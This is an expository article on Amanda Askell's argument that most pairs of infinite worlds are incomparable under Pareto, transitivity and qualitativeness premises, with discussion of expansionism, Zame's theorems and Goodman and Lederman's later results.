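# Askell's Pareto argument for widespread incomparability between infinite worlds

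## The problem of ranking worlds with infinitely many people

Infinite ethics is the branch of moral philosophy concerned with how to compare worlds that contain infinitely many people. A world is a complete way things could be, including who exists and how well each life goes. In her doctoral thesis at New York University, *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* (2018), Amanda Askell argued that most pairs of such worlds are incomparable, meaning that neither world is better and the two are not equally good.

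An infinite population is a serious possibility in cosmology. Measurements of the cosmic background radiation fit a universe with no overall curvature, which would be infinite unless space loops back on itself. The theory of eternal inflation, a prominent extension of the Big Bang model, also implies infinitely many regions fit for life, and so infinitely many people.

Utilitarians rank worlds with finite populations by adding up everyone's welfare level (a number for how good a person's whole life is for them) and calling the world with the higher total better. In a world of infinitely many people, all at level 1, the running total passes every finite number, so the sum is infinite. If the same people are all at level 2, the sum is also infinite, so the rule doesn't rank this world higher even though everyone is better off. Krister Segerberg made the same point with a firm that lasts forever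 and cares only about profit. A policy that earns 1 a year and a policy that earns a million a year have the same infinite sum, but it would be irrational for the firm to be indifferent between them.

If some lives are bad, total welfare may be undefined. Suppose infinitely many people have welfare +1 and infinitely many have welfare −1. If we count them alternately, starting with a happy person, the running total alternates between 1 and 0 forever. If we count two happy people for each miserable one, the total rises without limit, and if we do the reverse, it falls without limit. People have no natural order, so none of these ways of counting is the right one.

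### Better, equally good, incomparable

A ranking that doesn't use totals has to compare worlds directly. The basic relation is "at least as good as", and the others are defined from it. World A is better than world B if A is at least as good as B but B is not at least as good as A. The two are equally good if each is at least as good as the other, and incomparable if neither is at least as good as the other. A ranking is complete if it leaves no two worlds incomparable. It is transitive if A always ranks at least as high as C when A ranks at least as high as B and B ranks at least as high as C.

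Incomparability is easily confused with equality because in both cases neither world is better. A small improvement to one world can tell them apart. If A and B are equally good, then any improvement to A, however small, produces a world A+ that is better than B. This follows by transitivity, since A+ is better than A and A is as good as B.

If two options are incomparable, improving one of them can leave them incomparable. In an example of Joseph Raz's, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, a person has to choose between a successful career as a lawyer and a successful career as a clarinetist. Neither career seems better. A slightly better legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one, so the original two weren't equally good. If A and B are incomparable, though, B can't be at least as good as A+, an improved version of A, because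 by transitivity B would then be at least as good as A. So A+ is either better than B or incomparable with it.

(Some philosophers, following Ruth Chang, think two things can also be "on a par", a fourth way of comparing. Askell sets this aside, because her cases lack the mix of different kinds of value that usually motivates it.)

### Pareto against anonymity

When totals fail, the natural alternative is to compare worlds person by person. By the Pareto principle, if two worlds contain the same people and nobody is worse off in the first, then the first is at least as good, and it is better if someone is also better off in it. This ranks the world where everyone is at level 2 above the world where everyone is at level 1, without adding up welfare. But the principle is quite weak. It gives no ranking if one person drops from 2 to 1 while infinitely many others rise from 1 to 2, or if even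 one person exists in only one of the worlds.

Comparing worlds by people rather than by moments of time makes no difference in a finite world. Five people who each enjoy 10 units of welfare a year for fifty years get 2,500 units in total, whether we add up the years or the lives first. But James Cain found an infinite case where it matters. Infinitely many immortal people stand at fixed places in space, and a sphere one foot across starts to grow by a foot a year. Everyone inside the sphere suffers and everyone outside is happy. At any given moment, infinitely many people are happy and only finitely many are suffering, yet each person gets a finite stretch of happiness followed by an eternity of suffering. If we compare this world moment by moment with the reverse one, where a sphere of happiness spreads through a suffering universe, the world with the spreading suffering is better, but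 if we compare them life by life, it is much worse. Askell thinks we should compare lives, as does Larry Temkin, whom she quotes on the point.

Pareto makes a ranking sensitive to gains. Many people also want a ranking to be impartial, so that it makes no difference whether Ann is at 7 and Ben at 5 or the other way round. Strong Anonymity is the most ambitious version of this idea: rearranging welfare levels among people, even infinitely many of them, gives an equally good world. For infinite populations it contradicts Pareto. Take two worlds, U and V, with the same people in both:

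| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | ... |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World U | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ... |
| World V | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ... |

Person 2 is better off in V and nobody is worse off, so V is better by Pareto. But V is also a rearrangement of U. Leave person 1 alone. Give person 3's 1 to person 2, person 5's 1 to person 3, person 7's 1 to person 5, and so on down the line. Send the zeros the other way, from person 2 to person 4, from person 4 to person 6, and so on. Every level in U now has exactly one owner in V, with nothing added and nothing lost, so by Strong Anonymity the two worlds are equally good. V cannot be both better than U and equally good. The shuffle works only because the line has no end: in a finite line, somebody near the end would have to give up a 1 and get no other 1 in return. (Luc Van Liedekerke devised the example, with moments of time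 where the table has people.)

A weaker Pareto principle that applies only when everybody gains has the same problem. In a world with one person at each integer welfare level, positive and negative, raising everyone's welfare by one benefits everybody but still leaves exactly one person at each level. Joel David Hamkins and Barbara Montero, who proposed cases of this kind, concluded that Pareto fails in infinite worlds.

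Most authors kept Pareto and gave up Strong Anonymity. It is hard to believe that making someone's life better, without making anyone else's worse, could fail to improve the world. Peter Vallentyne called Pareto a "core commitment of utilitarianism", and Yew-Kwang Ng found principles like it so compelling that one would sooner drop the neutrality that conflicts with them. Some impartiality can still be kept through Finite Anonymity, which is Strong Anonymity limited to rearrangements among finitely many people. It can't conflict with Pareto, because rearranging welfare levels among finitely many people doesn't change their total welfare. If anyone gains, someone else loses, so Pareto never implies that either world is better.

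The economist Luc Lauwers pointed out that a rule can satisfy Finite Anonymity, a requirement of impartiality, while ignoring half the population. His example numbers the people and values a world by the level that the even-numbered people's welfare approaches. This rule ranks (5,1,5,1,...) no higher than (0,1,0,1,...). It breaks Pareto, so nobody would adopt it, but Finite Anonymity alone does not exclude it.

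### A ranking that nobody can write down

Pareto and Finite Anonymity together leave many pairs of worlds unranked. Economists have studied whether a complete and transitive ranking of infinite sequences of generations can satisfy both principles, and in 1980 Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that such rankings exist. His proof relies on the Axiom of Choice, the assumption in set theory that, for any collection of non-empty sets, there is some way of picking one member from each, even if nobody can state a rule for the picking. A proof of this kind can show that a ranking exists without producing one.

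Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, showed that no proof can avoid this. In a simple case, a separate fair coin flip sets each person's level at 0 or 1 in each of two worlds. Suppose a complete ranking satisfies Pareto and Finite Anonymity and is "measurable", which means roughly that there is a definite probability that one random world ranks above the other. Finite shuffles never affect the ranking, and by a theorem of probability, the Hewitt–Savage zero–one law, an event that finite shuffles never affect has probability 0 or 1. So the first world is better with probability 0 or 1. By symmetry, the second is better with the same probability. These probabilities can't both be 1, so both are 0, and the two worlds are almost certain to be equally good.

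It follows that almost every random world is equal to one particular world, Z. If we turn over person 1's coin in each random world, the resulting worlds are just as random as the originals, so almost all of them should equal Z too. But by Pareto each new world is better or worse than its original, so the two can't both equal Z. The ranking therefore cannot be measurable.

Mathematicians cannot construct non-measurable objects explicitly. Zame inferred that the standard axioms cannot settle whether such a ranking exists if one replaces the Axiom of Choice with a weaker principle that suffices for nearly all of formal economics. Even with the full axiom, nobody can define a ranking by a formula of set theory and prove that it meets the conditions. Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, used combinatorics to reach the similar result that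 a ranking satisfying Pareto and Finite Anonymity is either incomplete or has no explicit description.

The thesis gets two details of this work wrong. Askell reports that the existence of the ranking is undecided even given the full Axiom of Choice, but Svensson's proof shows that the ranking exists given that axiom. She also repeats a further theorem of Zame's, which says that any strict ranking that ignores finite shuffles must leave almost all pairs of worlds unranked. Greinecker and Nielsen show that this theorem is false in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, a correction with the same title as Zame's paper. Their counterexample is a complete ranking that satisfies Pareto and Finite Anonymity and puts one world strictly above the other in almost every pair. Zame's other results still hold. So the economists' theorems show that a complete ranking would be of little practical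 use, but they do not show that most worlds are incomparable. That conclusion needs Askell's own argument, which relies on neither of the mistaken claims.

### Clement and Stormy

Her main example is an endless sea with infinitely many islands and four people on each. All of them are born at the same time and live for exactly fifty years. In one version, Clement, the islands are full of fruit, the weather is always good, and three people on every island are happy while one is miserable. In the other, Stormy, there are insects, rain and hurricanes, and three people on every island are miserable while one is happy. The two worlds have no people in common. If you could bring about one of them, it seems obvious that you should choose Clement, and choosing Stormy seems wrong to many people.

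It is surprisingly hard to say why. Both worlds contain infinitely many happy people and infinitely many miserable people, and the infinities are the same size, so the worlds don't differ in how many people are happy or miserable. The Pareto principle does not apply, because nobody lives in both worlds.

One theory, expansionism, does deliver the verdict. Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan defended it first, and Frank Arntzenius more recently. On this view, we start from any place and time and let a region grow outwards at a uniform rate in space and in time. The region is finite at each stage, so the welfare inside it has an ordinary total. One world is better than another if, wherever the region starts, its total eventually becomes higher and stays higher. If a happy life counts as 1 and a miserable life as 0, then once the region contains ten whole islands for their full fifty years, Clement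 has a total of 30 and Stormy has 10. The gap widens by two with each new island. The region may cut through some islands at its edge, but the edge grows more slowly than the area inside, so this never closes the gap for long, and Clement comes out better wherever the region starts.

Expansionism conflicts with Pareto in other cases, and Askell rejects it for that reason. The thesis argues that no more careful rule can rank Clement above Stormy either. Its premises are Pareto, transitivity, and two principles that together stop a ranking from depending on who the people are. It does not assume Finite Anonymity, which matters because someone who thinks that welfare should go to those who deserve it could reasonably reject that principle. Askell argues from these four premises that Clement and Stormy are incomparable, as are most other pairs of infinite worlds, whether their populations are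 the same, partly shared or wholly different. Appealing to how the people are spread over the islands, or to any other feature that doesn't depend on who is who, does not make them comparable. If she is right, no complete ranking meets her premises, not even one of the kind that Lauwers and Zame showed to be impossible to describe.

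## The four-world argument and how far it reaches

Strong Anonymity clashes with Pareto because it compares a world with a shuffled version of itself. Askell replaces it with two premises about pairs of worlds. One pair is a qualitative duplicate of another if they differ only in which particular people fill the roles. Qualitativeness is the premise that duplicate pairs have the same ranking. If A is at least as good as B, and the pair C and D duplicates the pair A and B, then C is at least as good as D. If this premise were false, you could know how many people live in two worlds and how well their lives go, and still be unable to rank the worlds without knowing whether the president is Obama or somebody exactly like him.

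The other premise, the Permutation Principle, guarantees that the duplicates exist. For any pair of worlds and any one-to-one reassignment of people to its roles, there is a duplicate pair with those people in those roles. (Some philosophers doubt that people could swap roles so freely.)

The worlds U and V show why these premises don't conflict with Pareto. V is a shuffle of U, but only person 2's level differs: it is 0 in U and 1 in V. Qualitativeness does not make the two worlds equally good, because it applies only when we make the same reassignment in both. Whoever takes over person 2's role is at 0 in the new U and at 1 in the new V, so the new V is better than the new U by Pareto, just as V was better than U.

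Qualitativeness is quite weak on its own. It permits the rule that one world is better than another whenever its firstborn person is better off. Adding Pareto rules this out. Suppose Ann is born first and Ben second. Ann is at 1 and Ben at 0 in world A, Ann is at 0 and Ben at 1 in world B, and everyone else is the same in both. The firstborn rule says that A is better. Now let Ann and Ben trade places in both worlds, including their places in the order of birth. In the new A, Ben is born first and is at 1, while Ann is at 0. Everyone has the same level there as in B, so the new A and B are equally good by Pareto, and so are the new B and A. The new A is better than the new B by Qualitativeness, so B is better than A, which contradicts the rule. The four-world argument uses the same method on infinitely many people at once.

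### The proof for Clement and Stormy

Three people in four are happy on each island of Clement, and one in four on each island of Stormy. The two worlds have no people in common. Happy lives are at level 1 and miserable ones at 0. Clement's happy people form group A, and its miserable people divide into two infinite groups, B and C, for instance by odd and even islands. Stormy's happy people divide into two infinite groups, D and E, and its miserable people form group F.

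We can now pair the people in A one-to-one with those in D, and likewise B with E and C with F. This works even though Clement has three A people on every island while Stormy has a D person only on every other island. Both groups form an endless list, so we can pair the first with the first, the second with the second, and so on.

Everyone then trades roles with their partner. This produces Duplicate Clement, which has Clement's fruit and good weather but Stormy's people, and Duplicate Stormy, which has Stormy's hurricanes but Clement's people. A dash means the group doesn't exist in that world.

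| World | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clement | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Duplicate Stormy | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Stormy | – | – | – | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Duplicate Clement | – | – | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that Clement is at least as good as Stormy. Then:

1. Stormy is better than Duplicate Clement by Pareto, because group E is better off and nobody is worse off.
2. Duplicate Clement is at least as good as Duplicate Stormy by Qualitativeness.
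3. Duplicate Stormy is better than Clement by Pareto, because group B is better off and nobody is worse off.

By transitivity, Clement is better than itself, which is impossible. So Clement is not at least as good as Stormy.

The proof in the other direction uses a different pairing. We pair some of Clement's happy people with all of Stormy's happy people, the rest of Clement's happy people with some of Stormy's miserable people, and Clement's miserable people with Stormy's remaining miserable people. By Pareto, the new Duplicate Clement is then better than Stormy, and Clement is better than the new Duplicate Stormy. If Stormy were at least as good as Clement, we would again have a cycle. So neither world is at least as good as the other. This also rules out their being equally good, so they are incomparable.

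The proof doesn't use the layout of the islands. Any feature of the layout that is supposed to make Clement better is also in Duplicate Clement. So restricting expansionism to worlds that have no people in common doesn't help.

Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, give a shorter proof that no complete ranking fits the premises. They fix one infinite population and treat a world as a list of each person's welfare level. Suppose infinitely many people are red and infinitely many others are blue. In one world only the red people are happy, and in the other only the blue people are. Swapping each red person with a blue one turns each world into the other, so if either world were better, the other would be better too. Neither world is therefore better. If they were equally good, making one red person unhappy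 would make the red world worse than the blue world. But infinitely many red people would still be happy, so we could swap them with the blue people as before, and the blue world would also be worse than the red one. So the original two worlds are not equally good either.

Goodman (2025) reached the same conclusion with a different argument in *Permutation-invariant social welfare orders are anonymous*. He proved that if a ranking is complete, this kind of Qualitativeness implies Strong Anonymity. Since Strong Anonymity contradicts Pareto, anyone who keeps Pareto and Qualitativeness must give up completeness.

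### When the argument works

The proof depends on upgrades, which are one-to-one pairings of the people in one world with the people in another. In an upgrade from the first world to the second, nobody is paired with someone at a lower welfare level, and somebody is paired with someone at a higher one. If worlds A and B have no people in common and there is an upgrade from A to B, then A is not at least as good as B. If there is also an upgrade from B to A, the two worlds are incomparable. Oddly, the first pairing above is an upgrade from sunny Clement to Stormy.

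Upgrades in both directions are impossible between finite worlds, because an upgrade between them always raises the total, and each world would need a higher total than the other. In infinite worlds the condition is easy to meet. It is enough that both worlds have infinitely many people at the same top level and infinitely many at the same bottom level, as long as we can number everyone 1, 2, 3 and so on. The levels in between can differ. For example, a world with infinitely many people at each of levels 1, 4 and 5 is incomparable with a world of different people that has infinitely many at each of levels 1, 3 and 5.

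If the same people live in both worlds, an ordinary upgrade is not enough. A world with infinitely many happy people and infinitely many miserable ones has an upgrade to itself, since we can match some of the miserable people to happy ones and still have enough of both left over for everyone else. The simple condition would then prove that the world is not as good as itself. The proof fails because each person exists in both worlds, so any reassignment of people has to apply to both worlds at once. The matching must therefore never lead from someone's level in the first world to a lower level in the second, whether we follow it forwards or backwards. Swapping people in pairs is the easiest way to meet this condition, because a swap is the same in both directions.

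One of Askell's examples has three infinite groups, A, B and C, at levels 1, 3 and 7 in world P and 7, 4 and 1 in world Q. Whether Q seems better depends on how we match people in A with people in C. If we match them one to one, A's gains cancel C's losses, and Q seems better because each person in B gains 1. But the groups are infinite, so we could just as well match each person in A with two in C, and then the losses would outweigh the gains.

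To show that P is not at least as good as Q, split A into two infinite groups, A1 and A2, and let A2 swap roles with C. Everyone else keeps the same role.

| World | A1 | A2 | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Q | 7 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Duplicate P | 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Duplicate Q | 7 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

By Pareto, Q is better than Duplicate P, and Duplicate Q is better than P. If P were at least as good as Q, Duplicate P would be at least as good as Duplicate Q, and Q would then be better than itself. So P is not at least as good as Q. To show that Q is not at least as good as P, we split C instead, and swap one part with A and the other with B. The new Duplicate P has A and B at 7 and the two parts of C at 1 and 3, so it is better than Q. The new Duplicate Q has A and B at 1 and the two parts of C at 7 and 4, so it is worse than P. If Q were at least as good as P, Duplicate Q would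 be at least as good as Duplicate P, and P would then be better than itself.

Some pairs need a longer chain. Suppose that one infinite group is at 4 in world R and at 2 in world S, a second is at 2 in R and absent from S, and a third is absent from R and at 4 in S. One swap can't produce the cycle, because the people who exist in both worlds can trade roles only with each other, and they are all better off in R. Askell's cyclic argument uses two duplicate pairs instead of one: R′ and S′, and R″ and S″. She assigns people to roles so that R′ has the same people as S, R″ has the same people as S′, and R has the same people as S″. By Pareto, the R world is better in each of these three comparisons. Now suppose S is at least as good as R. Then S′ is at least as good as R′, and S″ is at least as good as R″. This produces a cycle: S is at least as good as R, which is better than S″, which is at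 least as good as R″, which is better than S′, which is at least as good as R′, which is better than S. A similar chain, with some extra people who exist in neither R nor S, shows that R is not at least as good as S.

### What we can still rank

These arguments do not show that every pair Pareto leaves unranked is incomparable. Askell's example of an open case compares a world with infinitely many people at 4 and infinitely many at 1 to a world with infinitely many at 3 and infinitely many at 2. The first world has no upgrade to the second, because the second has nobody at 4 or above to match with the people at 4. Nor does the second have an upgrade to the first, because somebody at 2 or 3 would have to be matched with a person at 1, who is worse off.

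Askell narrows the gap with Arntzenius's Weak People Criterion, which is stronger than Pareto. To compare two worlds, we subtract each possible person's level in the second world from their level in the first, and add up the differences. People who don't exist in a world count as having level 0 there, the level of a life that is neither good nor bad for the person. The first world is better if the sum is positive, and the two are equally good if it is zero. The sum may be infinite, but if it depends on the order in which we add the differences, the criterion gives no ranking.

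This criterion ranks many pairs that Pareto does not. If infinitely many people gain 2 and one person loses 1, the change is an improvement. So is adding people with good lives without making anyone else worse off. But the criterion also makes more pairs incomparable. Compare a world with infinitely many people at 3 and infinitely many at 0 with a world of entirely different people, all at 3. There is no upgrade from the all-3 world to the mixed one. But if absent people count as 0, we can add infinitely many people at 0 to the all-3 world without making it better or worse. Then both worlds have infinitely many people at 3 and infinitely many at 0, so they are incomparable, and the original two must be incomparable too.

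The criterion is least helpful when two worlds share nobody. If everyone in one infinite world has welfare 2 and everyone in the other has welfare 1, the differences are +2 infinitely often and −1 infinitely often, so their sum depends on the order in which they are added. *Infinite utility* (2021) lists the Weak People Criterion among the person-by-person principles that have trouble with such cases. According to the paper, when two infinite worlds share no people, we can infer little about how to rank them from the higher welfare levels in one alone.

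Askell shows that ranking such worlds by something like an average conflicts with the idea that adding good lives improves a world. One such ranking uses the midpoint between the highest and lowest levels that infinitely many people have. A world with infinitely many people at 3 has midpoint 3, so it ranks above a second world of different people, with infinitely many at 3 and infinitely many at 2, whose midpoint is 2.5. The second world ranks above a third, with infinitely many people at 3 and infinitely many at 1, whose midpoint is 2. But the people at 3 in the third world could be the same people as in the first. The third world would then be the first with extra good lives added, so it should be better than the first.

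Askell also tried to prove that every pair the Weak People Criterion leaves unranked is incomparable. The proof needs a transfer principle that she herself thought poorly motivated. According to this principle, if A is better than B, it stays better after any number of transfers from people above 0 to people below 0, as long as nobody crosses 0. Goodman and Lederman point out that the premises of the proof contradict each other. A world with infinitely many people at 2 and infinitely many at −2 is better than the same world with the people at 2 lowered to 1. If each person at 2 gives 2 to a different person at −2, everyone ends up at 0, so the transfer principle implies that a world with everyone at 0 is better than the one with people at 1 and −2. But the Weak People Criterion doesn't rank those two worlds, so Askell's result would make them incomparable.

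Goodman and Lederman have a better argument for nearly the same conclusion. They use three axioms for transitive rankings of worlds with one fixed infinite population. Two are Pareto and Permutation Invariance, which is their version of Qualitativeness. The third, Quasi-Independence, is about mixtures of two worlds, in which each person gets a weighted average of their welfare levels in the two. It requires that if W is at least as good as V, then W mixed with any third world is at least as good as V mixed with that same world in the same proportions. They prove that if each world has only finitely many different welfare levels, the largest ranking that satisfies all three axioms is the one that sums the differences person by person, as the Weak People Criterion does. "Largest" means that whenever any ranking that satisfies the axioms makes one world at least as good as another, this one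 does too.

With finitely many levels, the sum depends on the order exactly when infinitely many people gain and infinitely many lose. So on these axioms we can rank two worlds only if finitely many people gain or finitely many lose. This settles the open case of 4 and 1 against 3 and 2. If the same people live in both worlds, everyone at 4 loses and everyone at 1 gains, so the worlds are incomparable. If the people are different, the worlds are still incomparable, provided absent people count as 0.

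A simple case shows how the proof works. In a mixed world infinitely many people are at 4 and infinitely many at 1, and in a flat world the same people are all at 2. Suppose the mixed world is at least as good as the flat world. We can divide the population into ten infinite groups and reassign people to get ten versions of the mixed world, each with a different group at 4 and the other nine at 1. Reassigning people makes no difference to the flat world, so each version is at least as good as the flat world. Applying Quasi-Independence repeatedly, so is the average of the ten, in which everyone is at 1.3. But by Pareto everyone at 1.3 is worse than everyone at 2. Now suppose instead that the flat world is at least as good as the mixed world. The same reasoning, using ten versions with nine groups at 4 and one at 1, implies that the flat world is at least as good as a world with everyone at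 3.7, which also contradicts Pareto.

Quasi-Independence is a substantial assumption. Goodman and Lederman note that it excludes views on which equality matters in itself. Without it, their other axioms permit more comparisons. In one of their examples, the first world has an infinite group at welfare level 2 and everyone else, also infinitely many people, at 0. In the second world, the group is at 0 and everyone else is at 1. A ranking can put the first world higher without violating Pareto or Permutation Invariance, even though infinitely many people are worse off in it. The theorem holds without Quasi-Independence if there are only two welfare levels, as with Clement and Stormy. If a world can have infinitely many levels, the theorem fails even with Quasi-Independence, and nobody has shown whether a largest ranking exists in that case.

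### How common incomparability is

Askell claims that most pairs of infinite worlds are incomparable, and she supports this with a comparison to coin tossing. Two players each flip a fair coin in every round, and a player wins the round if their coin lands heads and the other lands tails. If each round stands for a person and the two coins stand for that person's levels in two worlds, then one world is better by Pareto only if one player wins at least once and never loses. The chance that a given player gets through even 100 rounds without a loss is about three in ten trillion, and over infinitely many rounds it is zero. The Weak People Criterion ranks one world above the other only if the losing player wins finitely many rounds, which also has probability zero.

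This shows that pairs we can rank by these principles are rare, but not yet that the others are incomparable. For that we need upgrades in both directions, and Askell says only that a random pair is likely to have them. We can prove incomparability if each person's level in each world is drawn independently from the same distribution, with more than one possible level. We go through the people in order. For each unpaired person x, we find an unpaired person y whose level in the second world is at least x's level in the first, and whose level in the first world is at most x's level in the second, and let the two swap. We can always find such a person because all the levels come from the same distribution, so there are almost certainly infinitely many of them. We can also choose at least one swap that leads to a strictly higher level. The result is an upgrade from the first world to the second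 that still works when the swaps are reversed, and the same method gives one from the second to the first. The two worlds are incomparable with probability 1.

This result requires Qualitativeness. The counterexample to Zame's theorem, which Greinecker and Nielsen (2025) also present in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams*, ranks almost every pair but cannot satisfy Qualitativeness.

The result also depends on both worlds coming from the same distribution. If the same people are always at 1 or 2 in one world and at 5 or 6 in the other, Pareto ranks every pair. If the levels are 4 and 1 in one world and 3 and 2 in the other, no pair has an upgrade in either direction, and the two worlds are incomparable only given an extra axiom such as Quasi-Independence. There is no obvious neutral way to pick two worlds at random from all possible worlds, and Goodman and Lederman leave open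 what share of pairs their largest ranking can compare.

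## Which premise could be given up

Askell also presents her result as an impossibility theorem. Pareto, transitivity, Qualitativeness and the Permutation Principle together contradict Minimal Completeness, the claim that pairs of infinite worlds we can rank are not incredibly rare. To keep Minimal Completeness, we have to give up one of the four premises.

Few people would give up transitivity. Larry Temkin has challenged it, arguing that different criteria can matter in different comparisons. Perhaps only gains and losses matter when two worlds have the same people, but the layout of happiness matters when they share nobody. Clement could then be better than Stormy, Stormy better than Duplicate Clement, and so on in a cycle back to Clement, without any of these judgments being mistaken.

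Askell replies that when criteria really clash, each judgment remains convincing even after we notice that the judgments form a circle. Suppose pay matters most when you compare two jobs in finance, and enjoyment matters most when you compare finance with the arts. A well-paid, unpleasant finance job then beats a badly paid, pleasant one, which beats a job in the arts, which beats the unpleasant finance job. She thinks the circle in the case of Clement and Stormy instead makes us doubt that the layout ever mattered.

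An expansionist may not share that reaction, but John Broome has a more general argument for transitivity. "Better" is the comparative of "good", so if A is at least as good as B, then A has at least as much goodness as B, and "at least as much" is transitive. Temkin agrees that the ranking would be transitive if a world's goodness depended only on its internal features. This doesn't help Askell, because on her view a world can be better than an exact copy of itself with different people in the roles. But Broome's argument requires only that goodness is a property of some kind.

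### Balmy and Blustery

Giving up Pareto is a more serious option, since it would let us keep expansionism and rank Clement above Stormy. Askell's main argument against giving it up uses two more island worlds, Balmy and Blustery. Three people in four are happy on each island of Balmy, and one in four on each island of Blustery. This time the same people live in both worlds, and they fall into three infinite groups.

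| Group | Balmy | Blustery |
|---|---|---|
| X | happy, three on every island | happy, one on every other island |
| Y | miserable, one on every other island | happy, one on every other island |
| Z | miserable, one on every other island | miserable, three on every island |

Balmy is better according to expansionism, because any large region of it contains more happy people. But the X people are happy in both worlds, the Z people are miserable in both, and the Y people are happy only in Blustery. Infinitely many people are better off in Blustery and nobody is worse off, so Blustery is better by Pareto. Balmy looks better only because the X people live close together there and the Z people are spread thinly. Askell considers this a convincing refutation of expansionism.

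Frank Arntzenius noticed the conflict with Pareto himself and still defended expansionism. Places have a natural order, he pointed out, and people don't, so places give us a way to compare infinite worlds. There are exceptions: in Cain's case of the growing sphere of suffering, the result depends on how fast the region grows in space compared with time, so expansionism gives no ranking. But Askell grants that it ranks most physically plausible worlds. That is a real advantage if a moral theory is supposed to guide choices. *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe* describes the failure to compare any outcomes that people actually choose between as a devastating problem for standard theories that add up value. The paper also raises a difficulty for theories that use time: according to physics, how remote an event is in time is relative. (Arntzenius has a version of expansionism for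 relativistic worlds.)

Askell suspects that the appeal of density comes from imagining a gamble. If you had to become somebody in Balmy or Blustery without knowing who, you might choose Balmy, where three in four people on every island are happy. But you would be an X, a Y or a Z. An X or a Z does equally well in both worlds, and a Y does better in Blustery, so Blustery is the better choice. She notes some tension between this reasoning and a principle from Cian Dorr and Arntzenius. Roughly, if the share of people with some feature approaches a limit in ever larger regions, your confidence that you have the feature should equal that limit.

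Her other objection is that, under expansionism, the world gets worse whenever happy people move further apart, even if their lives are as good as before. Using averages instead of totals doesn't avoid this problem. On an endless checkerboard with one person at level 2 and one at level 1 on every square, the average is 1.5. If the people at level 1 spread out until there is one for every four squares, the average in a large region rises to 1.8, though nobody's life has become better or worse.

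An expansionist could answer that these cases don't arise in practice, because we will never be able to move infinitely many people around. This is a reasonable defence of expansionism as a guide to choice, but a weaker one of expansionism as an account of which worlds are better, which is what Askell's premises are about.

### Other reasons to reject Pareto

Pareto assumes that people are what matters. Derek Parfit thought that a person's existence consists only in connected mental and physical events, and that this makes it more plausible to care more about the quality of experiences and less about whose they are. His view fits with Pareto in finite worlds, where improving somebody's life adds to the total of good experience, but it may not in infinite worlds. Suppose that in one world infinitely many people each live for one day, worth 1, and in a second world the same people each live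 for 100,000 such days. The second world is better by Pareto, but both worlds contain infinitely many days worth 1 and nothing else. If only the experiences matter, it is hard to say why the second is better.

Askell replies that we can accept Parfit's account of what a person is without concluding that people don't matter. She also argues that his conclusion wouldn't solve the problem of incomparability. We could adopt a Pareto principle for experiences, but very few pairs of worlds contain the same experiences. We could also repeat the four-world argument with experiences in place of people. Suppose everyone lives for three days, worth 1, 0 and 1 in one world and 0, 1 and 0 in another. Everyone's life is better in the first world, so that world is better by the Pareto principle for people. But infinitely many experiences are better in the first world and infinitely many are better in the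 second, so the two worlds are incomparable under the principle for experiences.

If we reject Pareto for experiences too, we need some other way to compare infinitely many good experiences with infinitely many bad ones. The obvious candidate is to use their positions in space and time, as expansionism does. So Parfit's view gives us a reason to doubt Pareto, but not a way to rank Clement and Stormy.

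Egalitarians may object that a gain for people already well off can make a world worse by making it less equal. But it is hard to say when one infinite world is less equal than another. One measure of inequality is the average gap between two people's levels. By this measure, (2,2,1,1,0,0) is more equal than (2,2,2,0,0,0). With infinitely many people at each level, though, the average depends on the order in which we count people.

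Uncertainty creates a separate problem. In *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, Hong and Russell (2024) explore a conflict between the principle that what is better for everyone is better overall and the principle that what is sure to turn out better is better on balance. In response, one could reject the Pareto principle for gambles but keep Askell's, which applies only to worlds.

### Matching people across worlds

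The verdict on Balmy and Blustery depends on matching people by their letters. We could instead match them island by island, pairing the miserable person on each island of Balmy with a miserable person on the same island of Blustery, and one of the happy people with the happy person there. The two happy people left over in Balmy are then paired with the two miserable people left over in Blustery. With this matching, Balmy is better for two people on every island and worse for nobody. A critic could conclude that Pareto gives no definite verdict until we choose a matching, and that expansionism conflicts with Pareto under only some matchings.

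But Pareto as Askell states it leaves no choice about how to match people, because it compares each person with that same person. As Askell points out, you could have been slightly happier this morning, or had slightly shorter hair, and still been you. If any difference at all would have made you somebody else, as some philosophers might say, then nobody could exist at two different welfare levels, and no world could ever be better than another by Pareto. Matching people by island replaces Pareto with a different principle rather than showing that Pareto is ambiguous.

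*Infinite utility* argues that we should make a replacement of this kind. It compares "people at times", such as the person born in the year 2300, whoever that turns out to be. The reason is that our choices affect who is born. Suppose we can conserve a natural resource or deplete it, one person is born in each period, and the two futures have no people in common:

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | ... |
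|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | ... |
| Depletion | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ... |

Conservation seems clearly better, but neither Pareto nor the Weak People Criterion ranks the two futures. If absent people count as 0, Goodman and Lederman's axioms make the futures incomparable. Parfit held that it should make no moral difference whether the later people would have been the same in both futures. If he is right, we can treat the people born in a given period in one future as if they were the people born in that period in the other. Conservation is then better for everyone after the second period. Time also gives people a natural order, so order-dependent rules can rank a future of (2,2,1,2,2,1,...) above one of (1,1,2,1,1,2,...).

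Conservation and depletion may be the most awkward case for Askell's approach, because societies face similar choices. But comparing worlds by people-at-times also has problems. The paper assumes one birth at each fixed time and defers the question of whom to compare if somebody is born a second earlier in one future.

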